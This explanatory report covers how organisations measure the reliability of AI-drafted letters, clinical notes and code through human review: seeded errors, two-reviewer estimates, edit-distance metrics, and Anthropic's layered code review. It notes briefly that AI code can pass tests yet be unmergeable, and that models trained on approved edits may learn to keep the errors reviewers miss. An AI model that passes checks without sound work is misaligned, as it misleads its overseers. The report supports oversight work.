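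When real errors are very rare, seeding can overstate how well reviewers would do without it. If only 10 of 10,000 letters were wrong, 50 planted errors would make errors six times as common, and people find common things more easily. The agency could keep the higher catch rate by continuing to seed, but if it stopped after a month, the rate would probably fall again.

### Comparing two reviewers

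Seeded errors only test for mistakes that somebody thought to plant. Having two people review the same real letters can give a rough estimate of the total number of errors. Biologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many of the next catch are marked.

Suppose two caseworkers separately check the same 1,000 letters, without seeing each other's notes. A supervisor confirms their findings, so that only real errors count. The first caseworker found 30 errors and the second found 24, with 18 in common. The second therefore found 18 of the first one's 30 errors, or 60%. If she also found 60% of all the errors, her 24 are 60% of the total, which must be 40:

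total errors ≈ (30 × 24) / 18 = 40

Together they found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), so about four remain. The first caseworker found 18 of the 24 errors the second one found, a catch rate of 75%.

The calculation assumes that an error the first caseworker missed is no harder for the second one to find. That is rarely true. Suppose there are really 60 errors, half of them easy to see and half well hidden:

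| Errors | Number | First caseworker finds | Second caseworker finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to see | 30 | 26 | 20 | 17 |
| Well hidden | 30 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 60 | 30 | 24 | 18 |

In the bottom row, the supervisor has the same three findings as before, so the estimate is still 40. But 24 errors remain instead of four, and the first caseworker caught only half of the errors instead of three quarters. The caseworkers agreed so often because both mostly found the easy errors, not because they copied each other.

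Anthropic's study shows this with real data. The true number of dangerous commands was 1,053. The automated check caught 937 and the testers caught 143, with 137 in common. From these counts, the formula would estimate a total of about 978, which would mean that both had missed about 35. They had actually missed 110. The testers and the automated check tended to miss the same commands, even though one might expect a person and a program to make different mistakes.

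The estimate can be too high if the reviewers divide the work. If one concentrates on income and the other on who lives in the household, they will find few of the same errors, and the formula will greatly overestimate the total. But the more common problem is probably that both reviewers miss the same errors, which makes the estimate too low, so the agency should usually treat it as a minimum. It can learn more by giving the second reviewer different information. Two caseworkers reading the same file will both miss a job that the applicant never mentioned, but the SNAP auditors who interview the household again might hear about it.

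## How editing effort is measured

Planting errors and checking letters twice both take staff time. Measuring how much people change an AI's drafts takes much less, because the software usually keeps both the draft and the final version. Machine translation researchers developed most of the methods years before language models could draft a letter.

### Time, physical changes and mental effort

Machine translations often contain mistakes, so translators correct them before publication, a task they call post-editing. O'Brien (2022) explains in *How to deal with errors in machine translation* that the name dates from when a translator could start editing only after the system had returned the whole text. Agencies hoped that post-editing would be faster than translating from scratch, and researchers wanted to check whether it was. Hans-Peter Krings, whose study appeared in English in 2001, argued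 that researchers should measure the time a person spends, the physical changes they make, and the mental effort of finding mistakes and deciding how to fix them.

Time is the easiest to record. To measure the physical changes, researchers log keystrokes or calculate an edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another under a stated rule. A simple version, the Levenshtein distance, counts the characters someone must insert, delete or replace. The distance from "drink" to "drunk" is 1, and from "He drinks" to "He is drinking" it is 6.

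Mental effort is much harder to measure. Researchers have asked translators to think aloud, which slows them down, or to comment afterwards on a recording of their screen, when they may have forgotten some of the problems. Eye trackers can record where people look and how wide their pupils are, but they are expensive and need steady lighting. Few organisations will do any of this, so most never measure the effort of a caseworker who thinks for twenty minutes and then changes one digit.

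### Edits per word

The best-known measure of physical changes comes from Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*. It is called HTER, for human-targeted translation edit rate. A person first corrects the draft until it reads well and has the right meaning. A program then looks for the fewest edits that would turn the draft into the corrected version. It can insert, delete or replace a word, or shift a run of words to another place, and each of these counts as one edit. The usual formula is:

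HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) / words in the corrected version

(The original paper divided by the average length of translations that people had written beforehand, so that nobody could lower the score by writing a long correction. An agency that corrects letters has no such translations.)

The paper's example shows why the person should correct the draft itself. A machine wrote "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times", where a human translator had written "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times". To match the translator's wording, the program has to make one shift, two substitutions and one insertion, which is four edits for 13 words, or 31%. Someone correcting the machine's sentence would only have to add "American", which is one edit for 13 words, or 8%.

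HTER gives every word equal weight. Suppose an AI drafts this 20-word sentence for a claimant who owes nothing: "You are required to repay the $412 that we paid you in March while you were working at the bakery." The caseworker inserts "not" after "are". The corrected sentence has 21 words, so HTER is 1/21, or about 5%, even though the edit reverses the meaning.

Another draft has this sentence, also 20 words long: "We have received the documentation that you submitted and shall commence your monthly payments once we finalise the remaining checks." The caseworker changes it to "We have got the papers that you sent and will start your monthly payments when we finish the last checks." She has replaced eight words without changing any facts, so HTER is 8/20, or 40%. By this measure, the harmless sentence needed about eight times as much correction as the one that demanded money the claimant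 didn't owe.

HTER also depends on the editor. Snover and colleagues coached their annotators to make as few edits as possible, and warned that scores would otherwise be much higher. Even so, the four annotators' averages ranged from 29.9% to 36.4%. Caseworkers have had no such coaching, so their edit rates partly reflect their habits. In *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization*, Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022) used edit distance to measure the workload of people correcting summaries. They mention an earlier study of AI-written notes in which one doctor edited only when there were substantial problems and another edited extensively.

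Editing effort also depends on the editor's expertise. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026) had two groups correct French translations of research abstracts about language technology. Experts in that field, whom the researchers encouraged to edit their own abstracts, had average edit rates of 14% to 24%, depending on the translation system. A group of four translators and linguists had rates of 7% to 11%. On the 24 texts that both groups edited, the experts fixed 72% of the errors and the second group fixed 54%, so the second group's lower edit rate partly reflects errors they missed. But about a quarter of the passages that the experts changed were correct both before and after the edit.

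### Measures that try to do better

Most edit distances overstate the work of pasting text. If a caseworker pastes a 60-word paragraph from the rulebook into a letter, HTER counts 60 insertions, although she only copied it. The Levenshtein distance also overstates the work when she moves a paragraph within the letter.

Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, borrowed a solution from file compression, which saves space by replacing a repeated passage with a pointer to the earlier copy. Their program splits a text into pieces, making each piece as long as it can while still matching something earlier in the text. It then calculates:

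compression distance = pieces in the draft and final version together − pieces in the draft alone

A moved paragraph adds only a few pieces because the program finds it in the draft. If the program also has the rulebook, a paragraph pasted from it adds only a few pieces too.

To test this, four accounting experts corrected an AI's answers to 200 questions with the right information beside them, producing 800 timed edits. The correlation with editing time was 0.71 for the compression distance and 0.68 for the Levenshtein distance, where 1 is a perfect correlation. When the program was also given the text the experts might have copied from, the correlation rose to 0.81 for the compression distance and fell to 0.59 for the Levenshtein distance.

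A second approach is to measure editing time directly. For *Time Is Effort* (Vadehra, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), eight professional editors made 17,367 timed corrections to English sentences. They took 31 seconds on average to correct an original sentence and about 27 seconds if a grammar tool had corrected it first. The paper also introduces PEET, a measure that predicts correction time from the length of the sentence and the number and type of changes. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.565 with the actual times and were off by 16 to 19 seconds on average, a large error when a correction takes about half a minute.

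The data are still useful because they show where the time went. Rewording had the largest effect on editing time, and punctuation had a larger effect than spelling. Editors also needed time to decide whether a sentence was wrong. If a caseworker checks a letter carefully and finds nothing to change, every edit distance will be zero despite that work.

*MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) describes a knowledge-aware editing distance, which is meant to account for the knowledge that a change requires. A language model lists the edits needed to turn a draft into the final text and gives each one points. Adding or changing something a writer would have to look up, such as a name, a technical term or an exact number, counts for three points. An ordinary noun or description counts for one, and a change of phrasing counts for up to two. Correcting the temperature of an experiment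 from 273 K to 298 K changes only two characters, but it counts for three points because the writer has to check the right value.

Fang and colleagues tested their measure on logs of people writing with AI suggestions. The measure had a correlation of 0.69 with editing time, compared with 0.59 for the Levenshtein distance. The table shows how closely each measure matched editing time in the two papers' tests. In the translation test, five translators each corrected all 1,047 text segments.

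| Measure | Accounting answers | Accounting answers, with the source text included | Translations, by translator | Writing with AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTER-style edit rate | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.26 to 0.38 | Not reported |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.55 to 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Compression distance | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.55 to 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Knowledge-aware distance | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 0.69 |

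The compression distance was clearly better than the much simpler Levenshtein distance only where people could copy from a source that the program also had. The knowledge-aware distance has a clear lead, but only in its inventors' own test. HTER's poor results are partly unfair because it is a rate per word, and a long text takes longer to correct than a short one with the same rate.

None of these measures would reliably flag the missing "not". The knowledge-aware distance comes closest to handling the style example, since it gives no points for rewording that keeps the meaning. But "not" is neither a name nor a number, so inserting it might add only one or two points. Deleting an invented diagnosis would also add at most two, because the scoring rules treat deletions as changes of phrasing. The points reflect how hard a change is to make, which can differ greatly from how much harm it prevents.

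### What products record

Most organisations will use whatever figures their software already produces. The simplest is the share of drafts that people accept unchanged, such as the invented agency's 97%. This figure can include drafts that nobody read and drafts that people later changed or discarded. In programming tools, "accepted" often means only that the programmer let a suggestion into the file. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) reports that programmers later discarded 62% of the autocomplete suggestions they had accepted and kept only 14% fully intact.

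Other products report how much of a draft survives. At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors tried an AI tool that listens to appointments and drafts the notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, give the vendor's formula:

share retained = 1 − (word edits / words in the final note)

The share retained is one minus an edit rate similar to HTER, but without shifts. The median note had 9% of its words changed, and doctors left 15% of notes untouched. But individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, so a hospital-wide average would be a poor guide to any one doctor's editing. The formula can give odd results when a doctor shortens a note. If she cuts a 300-word draft to 100 words, she makes 200 deletions, and the share retained is 1 − 200/100, or minus 100%, although every remaining word came from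 the AI.

The share retained doesn't show what is missing from a note. The doctors at Davis assessed 356 drafts for errors and found omissions, the most common kind, in 18% of them. *For the record*, a review of such tools, warns that reviewers may find omissions especially hard to spot. If the doctor misses one and makes no other changes, the software records the draft as fully retained.

The average share of AI output that people keep can also be far from typical. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026), which analysed 53,600 sets of edits, found that programmers mostly keep an AI suggestion nearly whole or delete it completely. If half the suggestions are kept and half are deleted, the average is 50%, but hardly any single suggestion is half-kept. It also found that editing drops steeply 15 minutes after acceptance, so a company that measures after one minute will get a higher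 share retained than one that measures after an hour.

Some researchers follow AI-written code for much longer, to see when somebody changes it. *Will It Survive?* (2026) compared 648,959 lines written by people and AI agents in 215 open-source projects. People didn't replace the agents' code sooner than human code, but whether it lasted longer depended on the agent, the period and the method of comparison. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) also found that the choice of measure can determine the result. A company that wants to use such a figure should define it before looking at the data, and remember that code can survive because nobody uses it.

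Time to approval, the time between opening a draft and approving it, includes interruptions such as phone calls and lunch. *QE4PE* (2025), a study of translators, dealt with this by removing any pause of more than five minutes between recorded actions. This is a sensible start, but a caseworker may read a long file for six minutes without touching the keyboard, so the agency should also count scrolling and opening documents as activity. Differences in the translators' working speeds affected editing time more than whether the screen highlighted possible errors, so it is safer to compare a caseworker's times with her own earlier ones than with a colleague's.

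Measures of editing effort can easily miss discarded drafts. Suppose caseworkers throw away 20 of 100 drafts and write those letters themselves, then change 5% of the words in the other 80. If the software calculates the edit rate only for drafts that became letters, it will report 5%, leaving out the 20 worst drafts. But caseworkers discard some drafts for reasons unrelated to quality, such as when a claimant withdraws the claim.

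Re-prompting may hide the most editing effort. A caseworker sees that a draft letter counts a lodger's rent as income and types, "The lodger left in March. Do it again." The AI writes a correct letter, and she approves it unchanged. If the software compares only the last draft with the final letter, it records an edit distance of zero and counts the draft as accepted unchanged, even though she found a serious error and had it corrected. O'Brien describes a similar difficulty with interactive translation, in which the system revises its suggestion after every word the translator accepts, so there is no single draft to compare with the final translation.

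### Recording edits so that they mean something

The agency should keep the AI's first draft, every later draft, the instructions people gave between drafts, and the version it sent. It should also keep discarded drafts, with a short reason for discarding each, and log active time separately from total time. These records contain personal data, so the agency has to protect them as carefully as the letters.

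A program can then compare the first draft with the final letter and list the changes, including those that people obtained by re-prompting. Next, someone labels each change:

| Label | When to use it | Example from a benefits letter |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | The draft stated something false | "$412" becomes "$142" |
| Omission | The draft left out something the reader needs | The caseworker adds the deadline for an appeal |
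| Safety | The draft could have put someone in danger | The caseworker removes a woman's new address from a letter to her violent ex-husband |
| Style | The wording broke a writing rule, but the facts were right | "Commence" becomes "start" |
| Preference | The draft was acceptable and the reviewer liked something else better | "Once" becomes "when" |

Changes labelled factual, omission or safety are substantive. A change can have two labels, but the agency should count it only once in the total. If a caseworker reverses the AI's assessment of whether someone had "good cause", the agency should list the reversal separately as a judgement call.

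Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, used a similar method on 200 AI-drafted medical notes that clinicians had edited. They sorted 713 edited passages using 11 labels. Tests, procedures and other orders came up in 40% of the passages, symptoms in 30% and medication in 27%, while only 7% involved tone or certainty. Edits in that hospital therefore usually concerned the medical content. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians also edit to meet billing and legal requirements, so an edit doesn't always mean that the AI made a mistake.

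Edits are hard to label consistently. Even after training together, Guo and colleagues' eight coders reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). One reason is that a change in wording can also change the meaning. They put a change from "due to" to "likely due to" under language and style, but another doctor might order more tests after reading that a diagnosis is only likely. The benefits agency should write down how to label such cases, have two people label the same 50 letters, and clarify the rules wherever they disagree. A language model could suggest labels for the rest, with a person checking all the changes it labels as style or preference in the most serious letters.

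The person who labels the changes should also note whether each one was right. Minder and colleagues distinguished between changes that fixed an error, changes that replaced one correct wording with another, and changes that made a correct passage wrong. They also weighted each error 0, 1, 5 or 25 by severity. With weights like these, demanding money that a claimant doesn't owe counts as much as 25 minor errors.

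Finally, the agency should report substantive corrections separately from the overall edit rate. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 draft letters from the same system. One changes 18% of the words and makes substantive corrections to 15 letters, while the other changes 3% and makes substantive corrections to 40. A manager who saw only the edit rates would send the trainers to the first office to find out what was wrong with the drafts, even though the second office made most of the substantive corrections.

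## What editing effort shows about reliability

When staff make fewer substantive corrections, managers usually conclude that the AI has improved, and researchers sometimes reason the same way. *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, a study of AI-generated notes in primary care, used the Levenshtein distance between a transcript and its corrected version as one measure of accuracy.

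Editing effort measures reliability only if reviewers find the errors, fix the ones they find, and change little else. If a caseworker misses a wrong payment, or notices it but lets it go because the correction form takes too long, the software counts the draft as good. If she rewrites correct sentences to suit her taste, the software counts a good draft as bad.

### Two explanations for fewer corrections

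At the invented benefits agency, caseworkers correct real errors in 2.4% of all letters:

correction rate = p × d = 4% × 60% = 2.4%

Suppose that six months later the correction rate is 0.6%. The AI's error rate may have fallen to 1%, or the AI may be no better than before and the caseworkers' catch rate may have fallen to 15%. The table shows both possibilities for 10,000 letters, assuming that caseworkers still spoil 0.5% of correct ones.

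| | Six months ago | Better drafts | Lower catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (p) | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Catch rate (d) | 60% | 60% | 15% |
| Errors corrected | 240 | 60 | 60 |
| Correct letters spoiled | 48 | about 50 | 48 |
| Letters approved unchanged | 97.1% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Wrong letters sent | 208 | about 90 | 388 |

The agency's software would show almost the same figures in both cases, but claimants would receive more than four times as many wrong letters in the second. The true rates could also fall between these two cases, since an error rate of 2% and a catch rate of 30% would also give 0.6%.

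Seeded errors can tell these cases apart. If the agency plants 50, the caseworkers should catch about 30 if their catch rate is still 60%, but only seven or eight if it has fallen to 15%. The agency can then estimate the error rate:

p = correction rate / d

A catch rate of 60% gives 0.6% / 60% = 1%, and a catch rate of 15% gives 0.6% / 15% = 4%.

Fifty seeded errors are enough to show which explanation is closer to the truth, but not to measure p precisely. If the caseworkers caught eight of the 50, the 95% interval for d would run from about 8% to 29%, so p could be anywhere from about 2% to 7%.

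The correction rate in the formula must count only changes that fixed a real error. If the agency counted all 108 changed letters in the last column, it would get 1.08% / 15% = 7.2%, which is far too high.

The mix of seeded errors affects the estimate too. In the earlier example, caseworkers caught 225 of 300 visible errors but only 15 of 100 omissions. If the agency planted only visible errors, it would measure a catch rate of 75% and estimate p at 2.4% / 75% = 3.2%. It would get the correct 4% by seeding both kinds and estimating their rates separately: 2.25% / 75% = 3% for visible errors, plus 0.15% / 15% = 1% for omissions.

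### Evidence that people edit bad drafts more

In some settings, the amount of editing reflects the quality of the output. In translation, Snover and colleagues found that their edit rate agreed with people's judgements of quality better than the automatic scores of the time did. Their annotators had been coached and were close to ideal reviewers.

In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) tested people with much less preparation. They asked 30 beginners to produce audio description, the narration that tells blind and partially sighted people what is happening on screen, for five short videos. For some videos, the beginners edited a draft from an AI that had only been told to describe the scene. For others, the AI had also received professional guidelines and information about the video.

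| | Simple prompt | Guidelines and context |
|---|---|---|
| Human share of the final description | 33% | 7% |
| Average time to finish | 31 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Descriptions deleted per session | 11.3 | 1.1 |
| Text edits per session | 5.6 | 2.4 |

A professional describer who reviewed samples of the drafts also preferred those made with guidelines, so ranking the two systems by the amount of editing gave the correct order.

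However, the edits mostly reflected how repetitive the drafts were. Of the 664 descriptions that people deleted from the worse drafts, 549 repeated something in a nearby description, and only 19 were untrue. One video, a neuroscience lesson, accounted for 423 of the deletions. A manager would be wrong to interpret the drop from 33% to 7% as a drop in factual errors.

The better drafts still contained errors, and most editors left them in. One draft said to turn the origami paper 45 degrees when the video showed a 90-degree turn. Only one of 13 editors corrected it. Another draft gave the wrong location for a circle on a diagram of a neuron, and two of 15 editors revised that description.

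The human share also tracked completion time less closely for the better drafts, with a rank correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.71 overall. This was mainly because people changed those drafts so little that there was less variation in the share. Editing effort may therefore be least informative to an organisation once its AI is good.

### Errors that doctors leave in

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary-care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained factual mistakes or omissions that could harm a patient, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

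According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to adequately address an error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. Even so, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

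These figures show that an edit is a poor sign that a doctor has caught the error. Doctors changed 55% to 65% of the erroneous drafts, but only about 25% to 35% of the doctors fixed a given error. Many evidently improved something else in the message and left the error in. A hospital that counted every edited draft as a caught error would overestimate its catch rate by about a factor of two.

The study was a small simulation with no real patients, and doctors might read more carefully when they know the patient. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained errors, which should have made the errors easier to notice than if they were rare.

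Some evidence is more favourable. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* lists a study in which clinicians' decisions to use AI-drafted replies correlated strongly with quantitative metrics. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words may be easier to catch than a language model's errors because they often make no sense in the sentence. A language model is more likely to write a plausible sentence about a symptom the patient never mentioned.

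Studies that examine only edits can't show how many errors clinicians miss. Guo and colleagues found valuable corrections in AI-drafted notes, such as changing "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. But they sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, and compared each draft with the final note, not with a recording of the appointment. If the AI invented a symptom and the clinician left it in, the symptom would appear in both versions and the comparison would not detect the error.

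Edits can also fall because people stop using the AI for difficult work. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* describes clinicians who responded to poor drafts either by editing extensively or by using the AI only for the sections they considered reliable. Suppose a doctor changes 5% of the words in the patient's history and 25% in an equally long treatment plan, for an average of 15%. If she starts writing the plan herself, the average falls to 5%, although the AI hasn't changed. The hospital should therefore report both how many sections the AI drafted and how much people edited them.

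### The time it takes to repair AI-written code

Unlike letters and medical notes, programs can be tested automatically to see whether they work. Comparing the test results with the time needed for repairs shows what measuring editing effort adds.

For its *Research Update* (2025), the research organisation METR gave an AI agent 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model. The agent's code passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers read 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's main code. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to get each one ready.

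Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but each still needed an estimated 15 minutes or more of repairs, with an average of 26. The original developers had taken about 78 minutes to do such tasks from scratch, so the repairs would have taken about a third as long. The repair times are rough estimates by people who hadn't written the original code, and an average of four cases could easily be misleading.

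All four submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. Only one failed to perform its main function properly. The test score didn't reflect the time needed for repairs, but most of that time went to meeting the projects' standards rather than fixing code that didn't work. A company with looser standards might have accepted some of the same code immediately.

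METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a larger follow-up. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes.

METR used this figure to adjust the AI's results. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted score is 34% / 68% = 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests still weren't good enough to merge. Better models have since replaced the newest one in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The AI also had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human developer would. METR reported acceptance rates and suggested that a future study compare how long people and AI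 agents take to produce a finished change.

Edit counts need a baseline because reviewers ask for changes even to work that others have accepted, as the 68% figure shows. The benefits agency could measure its own baseline by mixing some letters by experienced colleagues into the queue without saying who wrote them. If caseworkers change 9% of the words in those letters and 12% in the AI's, most of their editing of the AI's letters probably has little to do with the AI.

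Repair time is also becoming harder to measure. In an update on its developer productivity research, METR (2026) notes that some developers struggled to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while the agent ran.

### Other reasons the amount of editing changes

People stop editing when they are satisfied, which may be well before the text is what they would have written themselves. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 81 people who wrote texts such as wedding vows and apologies, sometimes alone and sometimes by editing an AI's draft. Editing brought the drafts closer to each person's own style, but the results still resembled the AI's writing more than they resembled the person's unaided writing. Yet the participants thought the edited texts represented their style as well as the texts they wrote alone. Two caseworkers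 could therefore make very different numbers of changes to the same accurate letter because one is easier to satisfy.

A draft can also anchor the person who corrects it. In the audio-description study, one editor noticed that a draft had left out a character hiding behind a clothes hanger and added her, but called her "the woman", as the draft did, instead of naming her as Rapunzel. Do and colleagues also cite research showing that experts edit a draft differently if they believe an AI wrote it, so an organisation could change the amount of editing just by changing how it labels the draft.

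Editors are especially likely to miss omissions when the draft needs a lot of other work. In one cooking video, both AI drafts left out an on-screen instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder. Among people who described the video from scratch, 14 of 16 included it. Five of the eight people who edited the better draft added it, but only one of the six who edited the worse draft did. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people who were busy deleting repetition had less attention left for what was missing. If so, a worse draft can lead to many more edits while editors catch fewer omissions.

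Targets and pay can distort the figures further. Suppose the benefits agency offers a bonus to offices that change fewer than 1.5% of letters. Its caseworkers now change 288 letters in 10,000, with 240 of those changes correcting real errors and 48 doing harm. Even if they stopped making harmful changes altogether, they would have to leave more than 90 errors they had found uncorrected to earn the bonus. Paying them for each change would instead encourage them to rewrite correct letters.

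Contracts with vendors can create similar incentives. Under Nevada's contract for AI-drafted unemployment rulings, state workers judge the tool's success rate, so a referee who overlooks errors would make the tool look more successful. An agency with such a contract should have someone other than the regular reviewers check a random sample of rulings.

Finally, editors may use AI to make their edits. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) had six language models edit human translations in 54 languages. The models changed between 87% and 99% of the passages, whereas professional editors had changed about 52%.

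The models' extra editing made the translations worse on average in eight of ten set-ups, according to an automatic quality score. The score compares each text with the human editors' version, which favours the original translations because the editors left many passages unchanged. The models were also open-weight and modest in size, and a stronger model told to change only errors might edit less. But if a caseworker asks a chatbot to "improve" a correct letter, it may well rewrite most of the sentences. The agency would then record heavy editing of a correct draft, so it should log when reviewers use AI and analyse those letters separately.

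### Training a model on people's edits

Developers use edits to improve models as well as to judge them. The simplest method is to train a model on the final versions. Lequeu, Labat and colleagues (2026), in *The GDN-CC Dataset*, did this with contributions to a French national consultation. Language models rewrote people's comments as clear, self-contained arguments, and five specialists in political science revised the results where necessary. Small models trained on the finished dataset matched or outperformed much larger models at reproducing the specialists' work.

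Scoring a model on how well it reproduces the outputs reviewers approved is a good way to pass on careful work, but it also rewards the model for reproducing the mistakes reviewers missed.

Suppose the caseworkers' catch rate at the benefits agency has fallen to 15%. The AI's drafts contain 400 errors in 10,000 letters, and 388 of the final letters are wrong. A developer who trained the model on those letters would be using examples barely more accurate than the model's own drafts, and every wrong payment that survived review would be treated as a correct answer. At a catch rate of 60%, only 208 of the final letters would be wrong, so they would be more useful for training.

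A second method uses only the letters that people changed. The developer pairs each draft with its final version and trains the model to prefer the final one. This avoids treating every approval as proof of a good draft, but it gives the 48 harmful changes more influence. They make up 17% of the pairs (48 of 288) at a catch rate of 60%, and 44% (48 of 108) at a catch rate of 15%. If a caseworker fixes the wording of a letter but misses the wrong payment, the payment appears in both versions, so the pair doesn't train the model to avoid it.

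A developer can also adapt a model to the way particular people write. In a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors, researchers built a tool to compare AI-drafted replies with real ones, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). Today's Hospitalist's *Writing patient messages with AI* reports that they also developed a system for training AI platforms to match doctors' communication style. The system improved the messages from six platforms and could save doctors an hour or two a day. Timothy Burdick, a doctor on the team, said that if a doctor has to edit 75% of a message, writing it from scratch may be quicker.

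Saving doctors that time is worthwhile, but it makes editing effort harder to interpret. A doctor has less reason to edit a draft that already sounds like them, so the number of edits would fall even if the draft were no more accurate. The doctor might also read it less carefully.

Over several rounds of training, these effects could add to the cycle that Mitchell and colleagues warned about, in which tired reviewers tend to approve smooth drafts. The model would learn to avoid the errors that reviewers correct and keep making the ones they miss. The agency would then see fewer edits after each update, which its managers could easily mistake for steady progress.

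The agency can prevent much of this by training only on letters that someone has checked thoroughly, which excludes any approved too quickly for a real review. It must also keep seeded letters out of the training data, or the model could learn the planted errors. Before using the new version, the agency should test it on cases whose right answers come from an independent audit.

### Comparisons, alarms and estimates

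Editing effort is most useful for comparing two systems under the same conditions. The agency should assign each case at random to one of the systems and give the drafts to the same caseworkers without saying which system wrote them. Lequeu and colleagues similarly picked one of four models at random for each comment. At first, their specialists could request a new version from a different model, but for the last quarter of the comments they had to edit the first version, even if it was poor, so that the researchers could see what each model got wrong.

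Comparisons without random assignment can easily mislead. In Guo and colleagues' study, 32% of the edited passages in one vendor's notes involved medication, compared with 22% in the other's. But the vendors served different mixes of doctors. The first vendor's sample contained 39 notes from family medicine and one from orthopaedic surgery, while the second's contained 15 and 14. The difference in medication edits may therefore be due more to the patients than to the software.

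Even a fair comparison of editing effort counts only the errors that reviewers notice. If one system makes obvious mistakes and the other makes subtle ones, reviewers will correct the second less often even if both have the same error rate. The agency should therefore measure a separate catch rate for each system, using the kinds of errors that system makes.

A sudden change in the number of corrections can also signal a problem. If the agency sends 2,500 letters a week and normally corrects errors in 2.4% of them, it should expect about 60 corrections a week, and the number will usually vary by chance between 45 and 75. If it suddenly rises to 100, the drafts may have become worse, the cases harder, or the caseworkers better at finding errors. The agency should investigate a fall to 15 just as quickly as a rise to 100.

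The correction rate can stay steady even when the error rate and the catch rate have changed. If the error rate doubled to 8% and the catch rate halved to 30%, the agency would still correct 2.4% of letters and no alarm would go off. The agency therefore needs to keep planting errors even when the number of corrections looks normal.

Without a catch rate, confirmed corrections give only a minimum for the error rate. If caseworkers fixed real errors in 0.6% of letters, at least 0.6% of the drafts were wrong. If the agency also planted 200 errors and the caseworkers caught 30, the catch rate would be 15%. The agency could then report that about 4% of its drafts were probably wrong, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 6%.

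## How AI developers and software companies review AI-written code

Software companies already have more AI-written work than their staff can read closely. To change a program, a programmer or an AI agent usually opens a pull request, which shows colleagues the proposed changes so they can comment before anyone merges them into the main code. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), the code-hosting site GitHub reported that, as of June 2026, agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month.

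The number of changes going into Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September. At ten minutes each, reading 30,000 changes would take 625 people a full eight-hour day. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) and two co-authors explain how the team behind Anthropic's coding agent handles this volume. They consider "did a human read the code?" an imprecise question and prefer to ask what could go wrong with a change and which check, automated or human, would catch it. Their goal is for most changes to involve at most one person, who may be the author, without increasing incidents or reverts (changes the team has to undo).

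### One change at Anthropic

Suppose an engineer wants Claude Code to reopen the folder a user last worked in. She describes the feature and Claude writes it, as it does about 90% of the team's code. Claude then runs the tests, and a second agent that did not see the first one working reviews the change.

The Claude Code team relies on tests for much of the assurance that reading code used to provide. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends three kinds. An end-to-end test acts like a user. For example, it might open a folder, restart the program and check that the same folder is open. A property test runs the program on thousands of generated inputs to check a rule that should always hold, such as "account balance can never become negative". A differential test runs the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results.

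Once the engineer opens the pull request, several agents look for bugs at the same time. Other agents vote on whether each suspected bug is real, and the system ranks the confirmed bugs by severity. A separate review looks for security problems. A failed test or an unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that an automated review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. It describes a review that caught a one-line change, of the kind people usually approve quickly, that would have broken a live service's login system. The engineer said they wouldn't have caught it alone. Osmani's *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (2026) explains that when the reviewing agents find a problem, another agent may fix it before the author returns to the change.

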